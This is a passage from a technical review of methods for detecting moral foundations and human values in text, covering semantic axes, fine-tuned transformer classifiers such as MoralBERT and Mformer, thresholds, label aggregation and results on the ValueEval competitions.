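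A transformer that reads whole sentences can help with this. Kwak and colleagues tried one on a single example, and the vector for "there was no ambience" was closer to "ambience is ugly" (0.62) than to "ambience is beautiful" (0.32). However, sentence vectors would make FrameAxis less transparent, because a score would no longer be a sum of contributions from separate words.

The poles of an axis may not be true opposites. One of the strongest axes for restaurant prices was pointless–pointed. "Pointless" makes sense as a complaint about a price, but hardly anyone would praise a price as "pointed". The axis worked because of its "pointless" pole, and the label on the other pole is misleading.

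Moral axes are open to the same objection. Hoover and colleagues treat virtues and vices as largely independent in language, since a post about someone's cruelty need not express any care. An axis puts the two on one line, so more harm always means less care. Subtracting one pole from the other may also remove the topic they share. Both poles of the care foundation concern suffering, and without that topic the axis could mostly reflect how pleasant the words are. The fairness and loyalty axes could have the same problem, because their virtue words are mainly approving and their vice words mainly disapproving. A delighted hotel review might then score towards several virtues without making any moral point.

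Finally, the moral axes inherit the dictionary's mistakes and can spread them to new words. The doubtful entry "immigrant" affects a word count only in texts that contain it, but in an axis it moves the vice pole of loyalty slightly towards similar words, which could include "refugee", "visa" and "border". Deleting "immigrant" from the texts before scoring, as Kwak and colleagues do with topic words, would not undo this shift. The researcher has to remove the word from the seed list and rebuild the axis.

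## Training a transformer to assign several moral labels

A fine-tuned transformer learns from hand-labelled texts which wordings tend to go with which label, whereas word counts and semantic axes apply a fixed formula to words a researcher has chosen. Because the transformer processes each word together with the words around it, it can learn that "not fair" is a complaint.

Two models of this kind are widely used to detect moral foundations. *MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model for each virtue and vice pole. Mformer, from *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, has one model per foundation and does not distinguish virtue from vice.

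### From a text to a set of scores

A multi-label classifier works in five steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An unusual word such as "unpatriotic" may become several tokens. It also adds a marker at the start of the text.
2. The transformer turns each token into a vector and updates it layer by layer. BERT and RoBERTa, a later version with better training, both have 12 layers and 768 numbers per token in their basic form.
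3. The start marker's vector serves as a summary of the text, because by the last layer it has taken in information from all the other tokens.
4. For each label, a small final layer multiplies the summary's numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a single number, z.
5. A sigmoid function turns each z into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each label has its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1.

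Mformer uses only the first 510 tokens of a text and MoralBERT only the first 150, so later text doesn't affect the scores. This rarely matters for tweets, but a news article would usually need to be split into shorter pieces.

### Training with cross-entropy

At first the final layer's weights are random, so the scores mean nothing. Training improves them by reducing a measure of error called binary cross-entropy. For K labels, it is:

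loss = −(1/K) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the coders assigned the label and 0 if they didn't, and p is the model's score. Suppose coders labelled the sentence "Our union stands by every nurse the hospital has underpaid" with fairness and loyalty but not care. The scores below are made up.

| Label | y | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | 0.82 | −ln 0.82 = 0.20 |
| Loyalty | 1 | 0.41 | −ln 0.41 = 0.89 |
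| Care | 0 | 0.36 | −ln 0.64 = 0.45 |
| **Average** | | | **0.51** |

Confident mistakes cost the most. If the model had given loyalty a score of 0.01, the loss for that label would have been 4.61.

For each batch of texts, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It adjusts the transformer's own layers as well as the final one. Mformer's developers used batches of 16 texts and tried between two and six passes through the data. They chose the number of passes using texts held out from training, because a model trained on the same texts too many times starts to memorise them.

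### Setting the thresholds

The scores become labels once the researcher sets a threshold. For the sentence about the union:

| Threshold | Labels assigned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fairness | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.3 | fairness, loyalty, care | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

The lower threshold recovers the missing loyalty label but adds a false one for care. Mformer's results show the same trade-off across thousands of texts. Flagging the top-scoring 20% of texts for care gave a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.48. Flagging the top 50% lowered precision to 0.58 and raised recall to 0.83.

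Labels differ in how common they are and how high they tend to score, so each usually needs its own threshold. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each label on a held-out set and applied it unchanged to the test texts. Choosing thresholds on the test texts would make the results look better than they are.

A threshold of 0.5 is a natural starting point if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 have the label. Mformer's scores are close to this, though less so for high scores on authority and sanctity. But 0.5 is usually too high to maximize F1. With perfectly calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach, or 0.28 for a label whose best F1 is 0.56.

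Mformer's developers also flagged a fixed share of texts in some of their analyses, such as the 20% of Reddit posts with the highest loyalty scores. This is a reasonable way to compare groups of posts, but it can't show how common loyalty is, because the researcher chooses the percentage in advance.

### One model or several

A single model with an output for each label needs only one copy of the transformer, and what it learns about one moral foundation could help it detect another. Separate models take more computing time to train and more space to store, but each can specialise in one label.

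Both teams tried a shared model and rejected it. For Mformer, the shared version's AUC was 11% to 19% lower. Preniqi and colleagues also found their shared model clearly weaker, and suggest that overlap between the labels made the task harder.

The size of Mformer's drop is suspicious, however, because it puts the shared model at roughly 0.7, below a much simpler classifier in the same study that reached at least 0.76 for every foundation. The training data may be partly responsible. The people who highlighted news articles each looked for only one foundation, and many news sentences have no label for some of the others. If training treats those gaps as "absent", a shared model learns from wrong labels. Fu and Rizoiu's newer, much larger model has one shared encoder and beats Mformer on Reddit comments and news, so separate models aren't always better.

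### With or without poles

Mformer's developers give three reasons for merging virtue and vice. What counts as a virtue varies between cultures, the theory gives no basis for treating the distinction as positive or negative sentiment, and having coders choose between virtue and vice adds another source of error. Merging also leaves more examples per label.

The argument for labelling the poles separately is that a classifier can perform quite differently on each. MoralBERT's F1 was 0.57 for loyalty and 0.32 for betrayal, and a single score covering both would have hidden that gap.

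MoralBERT distinguishes virtue from vice less reliably than its ten labels suggest. The Reddit coders hadn't recorded whether a comment expressed a virtue or a vice, so Preniqi and colleagues used the sentiment program VADER to decide. On those comments, the model partly learned to reproduce VADER's output.

### Rare labels

If only 5% of texts have a label, a model can reach a low loss by giving every text a low score. Preniqi and colleagues countered this by multiplying each text's loss by a weight:

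weight = all training texts / training texts in the same class

If 50 of 1,000 texts are labeled purity, each of them gets a weight of 20 and each of the others a weight of 1.05. Missing a purity text then adds 19 times as much to the training loss as an equally confident false alarm.

Weighting also changes what the scores mean. If a text has a 5% chance of expressing purity, a perfectly trained model with these weights will give it a score of 0.5:

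(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1.05) = 0.5

A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted scores therefore has much the same effect as a threshold of 0.05 on unweighted ones. Weighting can help a model learn rare labels, but the resulting scores need to be recalibrated before they can be read as probabilities.

### Turning votes into training targets

In MoralBERT's training data, a label counts as present if at least half of the coders chose it, while in Mformer's, one coder is enough. Mformer's developers argue that coders are more likely to miss a moral appeal than to imagine one, and that majority voting would leave too few examples.

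The rule for combining coders' labels makes a large difference, even for the same tweets. Mformer counts a label if at least one coder chose it, and by that rule 22.3% of the tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus express sanctity. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) counts labels by majority vote, and its figures for purity and degradation together come to at most 7%. A sanctity score of 0.6 from Mformer therefore means roughly a 60% chance that at least one of several coders would see sanctity in the text, though most of them might not.

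Some researchers remove disputed texts instead. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) measured how widely the coders' votes were spread for each text. One tweet about Freddie Gray, who died after Baltimore police arrested him, received two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. Discarding such texts improved a RoBERTa classifier's scores on the Twitter corpus, but helped little on Reddit comments and not at all on news. Discarding individual labels that didn't match those of similar texts helped on all three.

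But the researchers filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the test became easier too. The improvement doesn't show that the classifier would do better on a new collection, where nobody has removed the difficult texts. The second method may also discard correct labels on texts that express a foundation in an unusual way.

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) keep every coder's labels and train the model to predict how a particular coder will label a tweet. They add a small layer to BERT with separate weights for each of the 23 coders they found in the Twitter corpus, though Hoover and colleagues had described 13. Macro F1 for individual coders' labels rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

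Part of this gain comes from knowing how often each coder uses a label. A simpler version that learned only three numbers per coder reached 0.67, and replacing those numbers with each coder's label frequencies worked about as well. When Ren and colleagues averaged the full version's predictions for all 23 coders, the result matched the combined labels less well than ordinary BERT's predictions did, so ordinary BERT is probably the better choice for someone who needs one answer per text.

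### Early neural results

Hoover and colleagues tested several classifiers when they released the Twitter corpus in 2020. The best was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. *Performance analysis of the state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values*, a student project by Geadău, Murukannaiah and Liscio, gives that LSTM's F1 as 0.41 and compares newer models on the same tweets. Macro F1 was 0.47 for the project's own LSTM, 0.51 for fastText (a fast, simple classifier based on word vectors) and 0.60 for BERT.

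These averages hide large failures on some labels. In one randomly chosen test round, BERT and the LSTM both had an F1 of 0 for authority, subversion, betrayal, purity and degradation, while FastText scored at least 0.34 for each. BERT's macro F1 for that round works out at 0.40, far below its overall average, so its results must have varied widely between rounds.

### MoralBERT's results

Preniqi and colleagues combined 20,628 tweets on six of the seven subjects in the Twitter corpus, 13,995 Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. They trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest.

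A second version of the model uses domain-adversarial training, a technique from *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023). An extra output predicts which platform a text came from, and training adjusts the transformer so that the platform becomes harder to predict but the moral label can still be predicted. This is meant to stop the model from relying on features specific to one platform, such as hashtags.

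The comparison methods were the MoralStrength lexicon (a word list with scores for moral intensity), word vectors with a standard classifier, and the large language model GPT-4. The F1 scores below are for texts that have the label.

| Pole | Labelled texts | MoralStrength | GPT-4 | MoralBERT | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2,752 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Harm | 3,173 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
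| Fairness | 2,369 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cheating | 3,001 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 1,308 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Betrayal | 1,564 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 1,264 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Subversion | 1,126 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Purity | 715 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Degradation | 1,045 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | **0.26** | **0.31** | **0.45** | **0.48** |

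The word-vector classifier scored lowest, with an average of 0.16. MoralBERT scored higher than the lexicon on every pole except degradation, where it scored lower. This exception may have to do with Preniqi and colleagues leaving out the tweets about the #MeToo movement. Those tweets make up 60% of the corpus's degradation tweets, by Liscio and colleagues' counts.

MoralBERT's advantage over GPT-4 is less informative because MoralBERT was trained on thousands of these coders' decisions, while GPT-4 had only a one-sentence description of each label.

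Separate models for the newer liberty foundation reached an F1 of up to 0.66 for liberty and 0.45 for oppression. Liberty was more common in the data than any other label, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

### Mformer's results

Mformer was made by fine-tuning RoBERTa on a larger and more varied collection of 34,987 tweets, 17,886 Reddit comments and about 34,000 sentences from news articles. A tenth of the texts were kept for testing. Results were reported as AUC because the instruments being compared use different scales.

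| Foundation | MFD | eMFD | Word vectors | Logistic regression | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The method in the word-vector column averages seed words, as described earlier, and did hardly better than guessing. The logistic regression used sentence vectors from a transformer that had not been fine-tuned for moral labels. Most of the improvement over dictionaries therefore comes from combining sentence vectors with labelled examples, and fine-tuning the whole network adds a further 0.04 to 0.07.

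Performance varied more between sources than between foundations. On tweets, Mformer's AUC reached 0.91 for authority, but on news sentences it was between 0.71 and 0.75. Its developers suspect that the cause is the news labels, which come from passages that people highlighted in whole articles. A sentence that nobody highlighted counted as "absent" even if a reader had skipped it.

Fu and Rizoiu later ran both published models on these three sources. Mformer's F1 was 0.77 for tweets, 0.66 for Reddit and 0.53 for news, while MoralBERT's was 0.56, 0.49 and 0.33. The test favoured Mformer because it used Mformer's own test texts, apparently with Mformer's inclusive labels, and because MoralBERT had not been trained on news.

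### Why some foundations are harder

Published F1 scores are usually lowest for purity, degradation, authority or subversion. These labels are rare and coders disagree about them, so it isn't clear which causes the low scores.

F1 depends on how common a label is, so rarity alone can lower it. We can check this roughly for Mformer by using its published precision and recall to estimate how common each foundation was in the test set, then calculating the F1 of a program that flags every text.

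| Foundation | Texts with the label | F1 if every text is flagged | Mformer's best F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 35% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Fairness | 33% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Authority | 30% | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Loyalty | 27% | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Sanctity | 21% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Sanctity has the lowest F1 but the largest gain, and its AUC is only 0.02 below care's. The rarity of the sanctity label therefore seems to explain most of the gap in Mformer's F1 scores.

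The number of labelled texts doesn't easily explain MoralBERT's results. Loyalty and authority had almost the same number (1,308 and 1,264), but the adversarial version's F1 was 0.64 for loyalty and 0.39 for authority. Purity had fewer examples than degradation but about twice the F1.

An early comparison with a human coder also suggests that a lack of training examples isn't the whole problem. In *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017), a person with minimal training labelled 300 tweets that other coders had already labelled. The person's F1 was 0.76 for care but 0.62 for both purity and loyalty. The model's was 0.76 for care, 0.55 for purity and 0.70 for loyalty. A person doesn't need hundreds of examples to recognise purity, although a label's rarity lowers F1 for people as well as programs.

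Ren and colleagues argue that authority, loyalty and purity are more ambiguous than care and fairness. Coders agreed less about them. Giving the model the coder's identity also raised F1 more for these labels, by 20 points for authority, 19 for purity and 11 for loyalty, compared with 10 for care and 7 for fairness. Rarity may again explain some of this, since rarer labels tend to start with lower scores and have more room to improve. But coders used authority and loyalty about equally often, and the gain for authority was almost twice as large.

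The evidence for ambiguity is therefore strongest for authority. But it comes mainly from one group of coders, because MoralBERT and Ren and colleagues' model were both trained on the Twitter corpus. A few student coders with their own idea of what authority covers could produce the same pattern.

### Which words drive a decision

A dictionary score comes with a list of the words behind it, but a transformer's score doesn't. Liscio and colleagues tried to recover such lists with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word adds to a score. It compares the model's score with and without the word, for different combinations of the other words, and averages the differences. Suppose a model gives these made-up scores for care:

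| Words in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| "protect" | 0.50 |
| "children" | 0.30 |
| both | 0.80 |

Adding "protect" raises the score by 0.40 without "children" and by 0.50 with it, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The contribution of "children" is 0.25. Together they account for the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

Liscio and colleagues trained a BERT classifier for each of the Twitter corpus's seven subjects, then added up each word's contributions to the predictions across all the tweets. This produced 70 word lists, one for each combination of pole and subject. A word can have a large total because it strongly affects the predictions for a few tweets or slightly affects those for thousands.

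They then measured how much a pole's lists differed between each pair of subjects. The total distance between two subjects was strongly related to how well a classifier trained on one worked on the other, which suggests that the lists reflect something the models use. However, the way the formula divides by the number of shared words makes lists with more words in common look closer. For the same average difference per word, four times as many shared words halves the distance.

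The researchers also asked 159 crowd workers to look at the top ten words for three subjects and judge which were most alike. Their answers matched the calculated distances better for some poles than for others. This comparison tests whether the distances make sense to people, but not whether the classifier relies on the right words.

The test texts that Mformer scores highest offer less systematic evidence. For authority, they include a tweet and a news sentence that both mention "civil disobedience". For loyalty, two of the three contain "solidarity", and for sanctity one contains "sacred" and another "disgusting". At these high scores, the model seems to respond to much the same vocabulary as a dictionary. This might also explain why loyalty is easier to detect than authority, since people who appeal to loyalty often use a few distinctive words.

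However, Mformer does not repeat all of the dictionaries' mistakes. In 6,800 Reddit posts about families, MFD 2.0 gave higher authority scores to posts containing "father" and higher care scores to those with "mother", partly because those words are on its lists. Mformer's average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Passages that people mark

Word contributions show which words affect a model's output, but not whether a person would consider them good evidence. The *MFTCXplain* data lets researchers compare them with human judgments. It contains 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, about half of them hate speech. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three labels, starting with the most prominent, and highlighted the shortest passages that justified each one. The guidelines discouraged using the same passage for two labels.

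Two people labelled each Portuguese tweet. The overlap between their highlights (the words both marked divided by the words either marked) averaged about 0.6. They had already discussed their disagreements once, which raised the figure. Each of the other languages had only one annotator, so agreement for those languages is unknown.

Fu and Rizoiu used these highlights to train part of their model to pick out the relevant passages. Its choices overlapped with the human highlights by 0.62, compared with 0.14 without this training. Deleting the chosen passages lowered the score for the correct label by 0.25 on average, while keeping only those passages lowered it by 0.02. The passages alone were therefore nearly enough for the prediction, although the rest of the text often contained usable evidence too.

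Training on the highlights improved the explanations more than the accuracy. F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.69 on Reddit comments and stayed at 0.55 on news.

The highlights also may not show how annotators chose their labels. Moral Foundations Theory holds that people usually judge first and look for reasons afterwards, so an annotator who labels a tweet "degradation" and then highlights "mentally ill" may be justifying an impression that came from the tone of the whole tweet.

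## Finding Schwartz's 19 values in single sentences

Detecting Schwartz's refined values in single sentences is harder than detecting moral foundations in tweets. A classifier has to choose among 19 labels, some of which, such as benevolence–caring and universalism–concern, differ mainly in which people they apply to. A sentence from the middle of a news article also gives few clues. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, point out that the ValuesML coders saw the whole text while labelling each sentence, so a program that receives only the sentence has less information than they did.

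Most of the labels are also rare. Of the 74,231 sentences in the ValuesML collection, 49% express no value, 45% express exactly one and 6% express several. The shares in the table come from *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026). The last two columns give the F1 scores that Touché lists for the winner of a 2024 competition on the same data and for the organisers' baseline, a plain BERT classifier.

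| Value | Share of sentences | Winner's F1 | BERT baseline's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security–societal | 8.64% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Achievement | 6.38% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Conformity–rules | 6.19% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Power–resources | 5.07% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Universalism–concern | 4.89% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Power–dominance | 4.53% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Self-direction–action | 3.52% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Stimulation | 2.64% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
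| Benevolence–caring | 2.28% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Universalism–nature | 2.15% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Security–personal | 2.07% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 1.95% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Face | 1.83% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Tradition | 1.36% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 1.35% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Self-direction–thought | 1.24% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 1.04% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
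| Hedonism | 0.82% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Humility | 0.24% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The six most common values account for 61% of all labels. Humility occurs in only 107 training sentences and 31 test sentences, and the winner found none of the 31. Raising its F1 for humility from 0 to 0.38 would have raised its macro F1 by 0.02, as much as many of the improvements described below.

Rarity only partly explains why some values are hard to detect. Universalism–nature applies to about 2% of sentences but has the highest F1, presumably because people who write about the environment use distinctive words. Self-direction–action is more common but much harder to detect.

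### Two competitions

In ValueEval'23, the competition on short arguments, 39 teams competed to detect 20 categories of value. Each of the 9,324 arguments consisted of a conclusion, a premise and a note of whether the premise supported the conclusion. According to Legkas and colleagues, the winning team combined twelve transformer models and used one threshold for all labels, chosen to maximize F1. Its macro F1 was 0.56. The runner-up reached 0.55 with larger models and a threshold of 0.2. Earlier classifiers had averaged 0.25 on a smaller set of arguments, but they had to separate 54 narrower values.

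ValueEval'24 used the ValuesML sentences, either in their nine original languages or in machine translation into English. Legkas and colleagues' team won with a macro F1 of 0.39. The BERT baseline scored 0.24 and random guessing 0.06. The winning program worked in four steps:

1. It took the sentence together with the two sentences before it.
2. After each earlier sentence, it added a special marker for every value in that sentence. During training these values came from the coders, and during testing from the program's own predictions.
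3. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, turned all of this into vectors.
4. A separate set of final layers for each language calculated the scores. The best version produced 38 of them, one for "attained" and one for "constrained" for each value.

The team added separate layers for each language because the nine groups of coders had assigned labels at different rates. In the data open to participants, Hebrew had almost twice as many labels as English (4,992 against 2,590), although the collection has far fewer Hebrew texts. The English translation combines labels from all nine groups, so a model trained on it can be given different labels for similar sentences.

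A second task was to decide whether a sentence presented a value as attained or constrained. The best F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the BERT baseline. The evaluation covered only values that the coders had found in the sentence, so these scores don't measure the harder task of finding them.

The drop in the winning score from 0.56 in 2023 to 0.39 in 2024 could have happened without detectors getting worse, because the two competitions had different texts, labels and coders, and F1 depends on how common a label is. In 2023 the crowd workers had to choose at least one value for every argument, whereas half of the sentences in 2024 had none. The average value in 2024 applied to 3% of sentences, so a program that flagged every sentence for every value would have had a macro F1 of about 0.06. If the average category in 2023 applied to 15% of arguments (a made-up figure), the same program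 would have scored 0.26.

### Deciding first whether a sentence expresses any value

Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso tested many possible improvements in four 2026 studies. All four use the English version of the 2024 data, keep the official split into training, validation and test texts, and merge "attained" and "constrained" into one label per value. This makes the studies fairly easy to compare, but all the results come from one team and one collection.

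Half of the sentences express no value, so it seems sensible to remove those first. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to decide only whether a sentence expresses any of the 19 values. It reached an F1 of 0.74. Because 51% of the test sentences express a value, a program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.67. Their conclusion that the presence of values is "reliably learnable from single sentences" therefore seems too generous.

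They then used this classifier as a filter. If its score for a sentence was below a threshold, the program set all 19 value scores to zero.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Direct classifier, text only | 0.311 |
| Direct classifier with word counts from LIWC | 0.320 |
| Best version with a filter | 0.313 |

The filter made practically no difference. Yeste and Rosso chose the threshold that gave the best final result on the validation texts. That threshold was only 0.10, so the filter removed only the sentences it scored as very unlikely to express a value.

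A stricter filter would lose too many correct labels. Suppose 100 sentences express societal security. If the filter passes 80 of them and the value classifier recognises 60% of those, 48 sentences receive the correct label.

1. The filter rejects 20 of the 100 sentences. The second stage can't recover them, however obvious the value is.
2. The classifier finds 60% of the remaining 80, which is 48.

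Recall falls from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If the filter rejected only sentences that the classifier would have missed anyway, recall would stay at 0.60. If it rejected only sentences that the classifier would have found, recall would fall to 0.40. In general:

recall with filter = recall without filter × share of correctly recognised sentences that the filter passes

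The second factor can't be more than 1, so a hard filter can never raise recall. It can raise F1 only by removing false alarms. Suppose the classifier without a filter finds 60 of the 100 sentences and raises 60 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.55. With the filter, it finds only 48. To keep the same F1, the filter would have to reduce the false alarms from 60 to 28.

### Filtering by broader group

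A filter could also use the structure of Schwartz's theory. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* describes filters that first predicted broader groups of values, then allowed a value only if its group had been predicted. The groups came from the theory's four large groups and two other divisions of the circle. One separates growth values, such as self-direction and universalism, from self-protection values, such as power and security. The other separates values with a social focus from those with a personal focus.

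The table shows how well their classifiers detected the groups, averaged over the two groups in each pair. The first column of figures is calculated from how common the groups are, and the others come from the study.

| Pair of groups | F1 if every sentence is flagged | Best direct classifier | With presence filter, only sentences that passed | With presence filter, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
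| Growth / self-protection | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Social / personal focus | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Self-transcendence / self-enhancement | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Openness to change / conservation | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The classifier beat the trivial program by 0.25 on self-transcendence and self-enhancement, by 0.18 on openness and conservation, and by only 0.12 on growth and self-protection. The study describes growth and self-protection as the easiest pair and openness and conservation as the hardest, but growth and self-protection are also the most common pair.

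The last two columns show that the presence filter brought no improvement on the full test set, although F1 was as high as 0.77 on the validation sentences that passed it. That validation score excludes most of the sentences without a value, which makes every group more common among those that remain. It also excludes the sentences that the filter wrongly rejected.

The group filter didn't help find individual values either. For the values in the growth group, the best filtered system had a macro F1 of 0.271 and the best direct classifier 0.286. The direct classifier scored higher in seven of the eight groups, and the difference was statistically significant in four of them. Filtering by presence, then by group, would lose even more recall. If each filter passes 80% of the relevant sentences and the classifier has a recall of 0.6, the overall recall is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38.

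These results are evidence only against hard filters. A softer filter could multiply each value's score by its group's score, so that doubt about the group would lower the value's score without ruling the value out. The researchers suggest approaches of this kind but did not test them.

### Thresholds and averaged models

Lowering the threshold helped more than the filters and required no further training. Yeste and Rosso's direct classifier had a macro F1 of 0.281 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.311 at 0.3.

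Adding LIWC word counts, the two previous sentences or automatically detected topics to the text gave a smaller gain, about 0.01 in macro F1. Yeste and Rosso call these gains stable across runs, but they trained every DeBERTa model from the same random starting point. In their study of broader groups, which also used a single starting point, they advise caution about differences of less than 0.01 to 0.02.

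That study also credits threshold tuning with its largest improvement, from 0.41 to 0.57 for social and personal focus. But the models that scored 0.57 also used word lists or the names of people and organisations, and tuning the plain classifier alone raised its score to only 0.43. For openness and conservation, tuning lowered the plain classifier's score from 0.42 to 0.38. A threshold that suits a few hundred validation examples of a rare label may not suit the test texts.

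Combining several models in an ensemble gave a further small gain. Yeste and Rosso averaged the scores of three DeBERTa classifiers: one that used only the sentence, one that also used LIWC counts, and one that also used the previous sentences. If the three gave a value scores of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.38, the average would be 0.31, which is above their threshold of 0.29, so the sentence would be labelled with that value. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. Macro F1 rose to 0.332, from 0.320 for the best single model. In the study of broader groups, ensembles raised scores by up to 0.02, with significant gains in three of the eight groups.

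Yeste and Rosso present 0.332 as an improvement on the best English result in the 2024 competition, which they put at about 0.28. The 0.28 figure seems to be wrong. Legkas and colleagues report that they also came first on the English version, and the leaderboard lists 0.37 for their runs with RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained on English. Those models were much larger, however, and 0.332 is a good result given that Yeste and Rosso limited themselves to what one ordinary graphics card with 8 GB of memory could run.

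### Small language models

The same limit applied to the four large language models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. All had instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), and each prompt contained a sentence to classify and one-line definitions of the 19 values.

| System | Macro F1 |
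|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with 20 labelled examples in the prompt | 0.233 |
| The same, with a presence filter | 0.238 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 0.236 |
| The last two combined | 0.277 |
| Best single DeBERTa classifier | 0.320 |

Fine-tuning Gemma on the training sentences helped surprisingly little. The researchers compressed the model to fit it into memory and trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited what it could learn. A presence filter helped Gemma slightly, possibly because prompted models assign too many values, so a filter has more false alarms to remove.

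These models can still be useful in an ensemble, because their mistakes differ from DeBERTa's. For the self-protection values, combining DeBERTa models raised macro F1 from 0.321 to 0.342, and adding a language model raised it to 0.353.

### More context, larger models or written definitions

Studies often change several things at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of an improvement. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, varied three factors separately:

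- **Context:** the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two neighbours on each side, or the document, shortened around the sentence if necessary for DeBERTa.
- **Model size:** two sizes of DeBERTa, which they fine-tuned, and three language models with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, which they only prompted.
- **Moral knowledge:** nothing extra, or two short passages from a set of 58 that define the values, give coding rules or contrast neighbouring values. A program chose the two passages whose vectors were closest to the input.

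The table gives macro F1. The DeBERTa figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Sentence only | Document | Document and two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, base (184 million parameters) | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa, large (435 million) | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

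Adding the full document improved the scores of both DeBERTa models but lowered those of all three prompted language models. One explanation is that DeBERTa had thousands of labelled examples from which to learn how to use the surrounding text, while a prompted model may assign a sentence values that are expressed elsewhere in the document. More context didn't always help DeBERTa either, since adding only the neighbouring sentences lowered the large version's score to 0.207.

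Larger models weren't consistently better. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that the comparison between DeBERTa and the language models mainly tests the effect of training on this task, so it can't show whether size matters.

The passages raised the average score of every model with every amount of context, by 0.013 to 0.030. To find out why, the researchers replaced the two chosen passages with two random ones from the same set. For Gemma with the whole document, the random passages added only 0.001 and the chosen ones a further 0.020, so relevance mattered. For the base DeBERTa, which they retrained with the random passages, those passages added 0.027 and the chosen ones only a further 0.003.

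Yeste and Rosso conclude that including descriptions of the values in training helps DeBERTa, whichever descriptions are used. That is plausible, but even the random passages were about values. A test with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the content matters.

The average gains also come with many new errors. When the base DeBERTa received the document, the labels changed for about half of the sentences. Of these, 25% became entirely correct and 18% stopped being entirely correct. With added passages, the figures were 23% and 20%.

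Two sentences from one article show how this happens. In the first, a minister says that the country needs immigration to maintain living standards. DeBERTa had labelled it benevolence–caring, but when given the document and a passage on societal security, it switched to societal security, which matched the coders' label. In the second, an official admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa had correctly labelled it conformity–rules, but when given the same passage, it wrongly added societal security.

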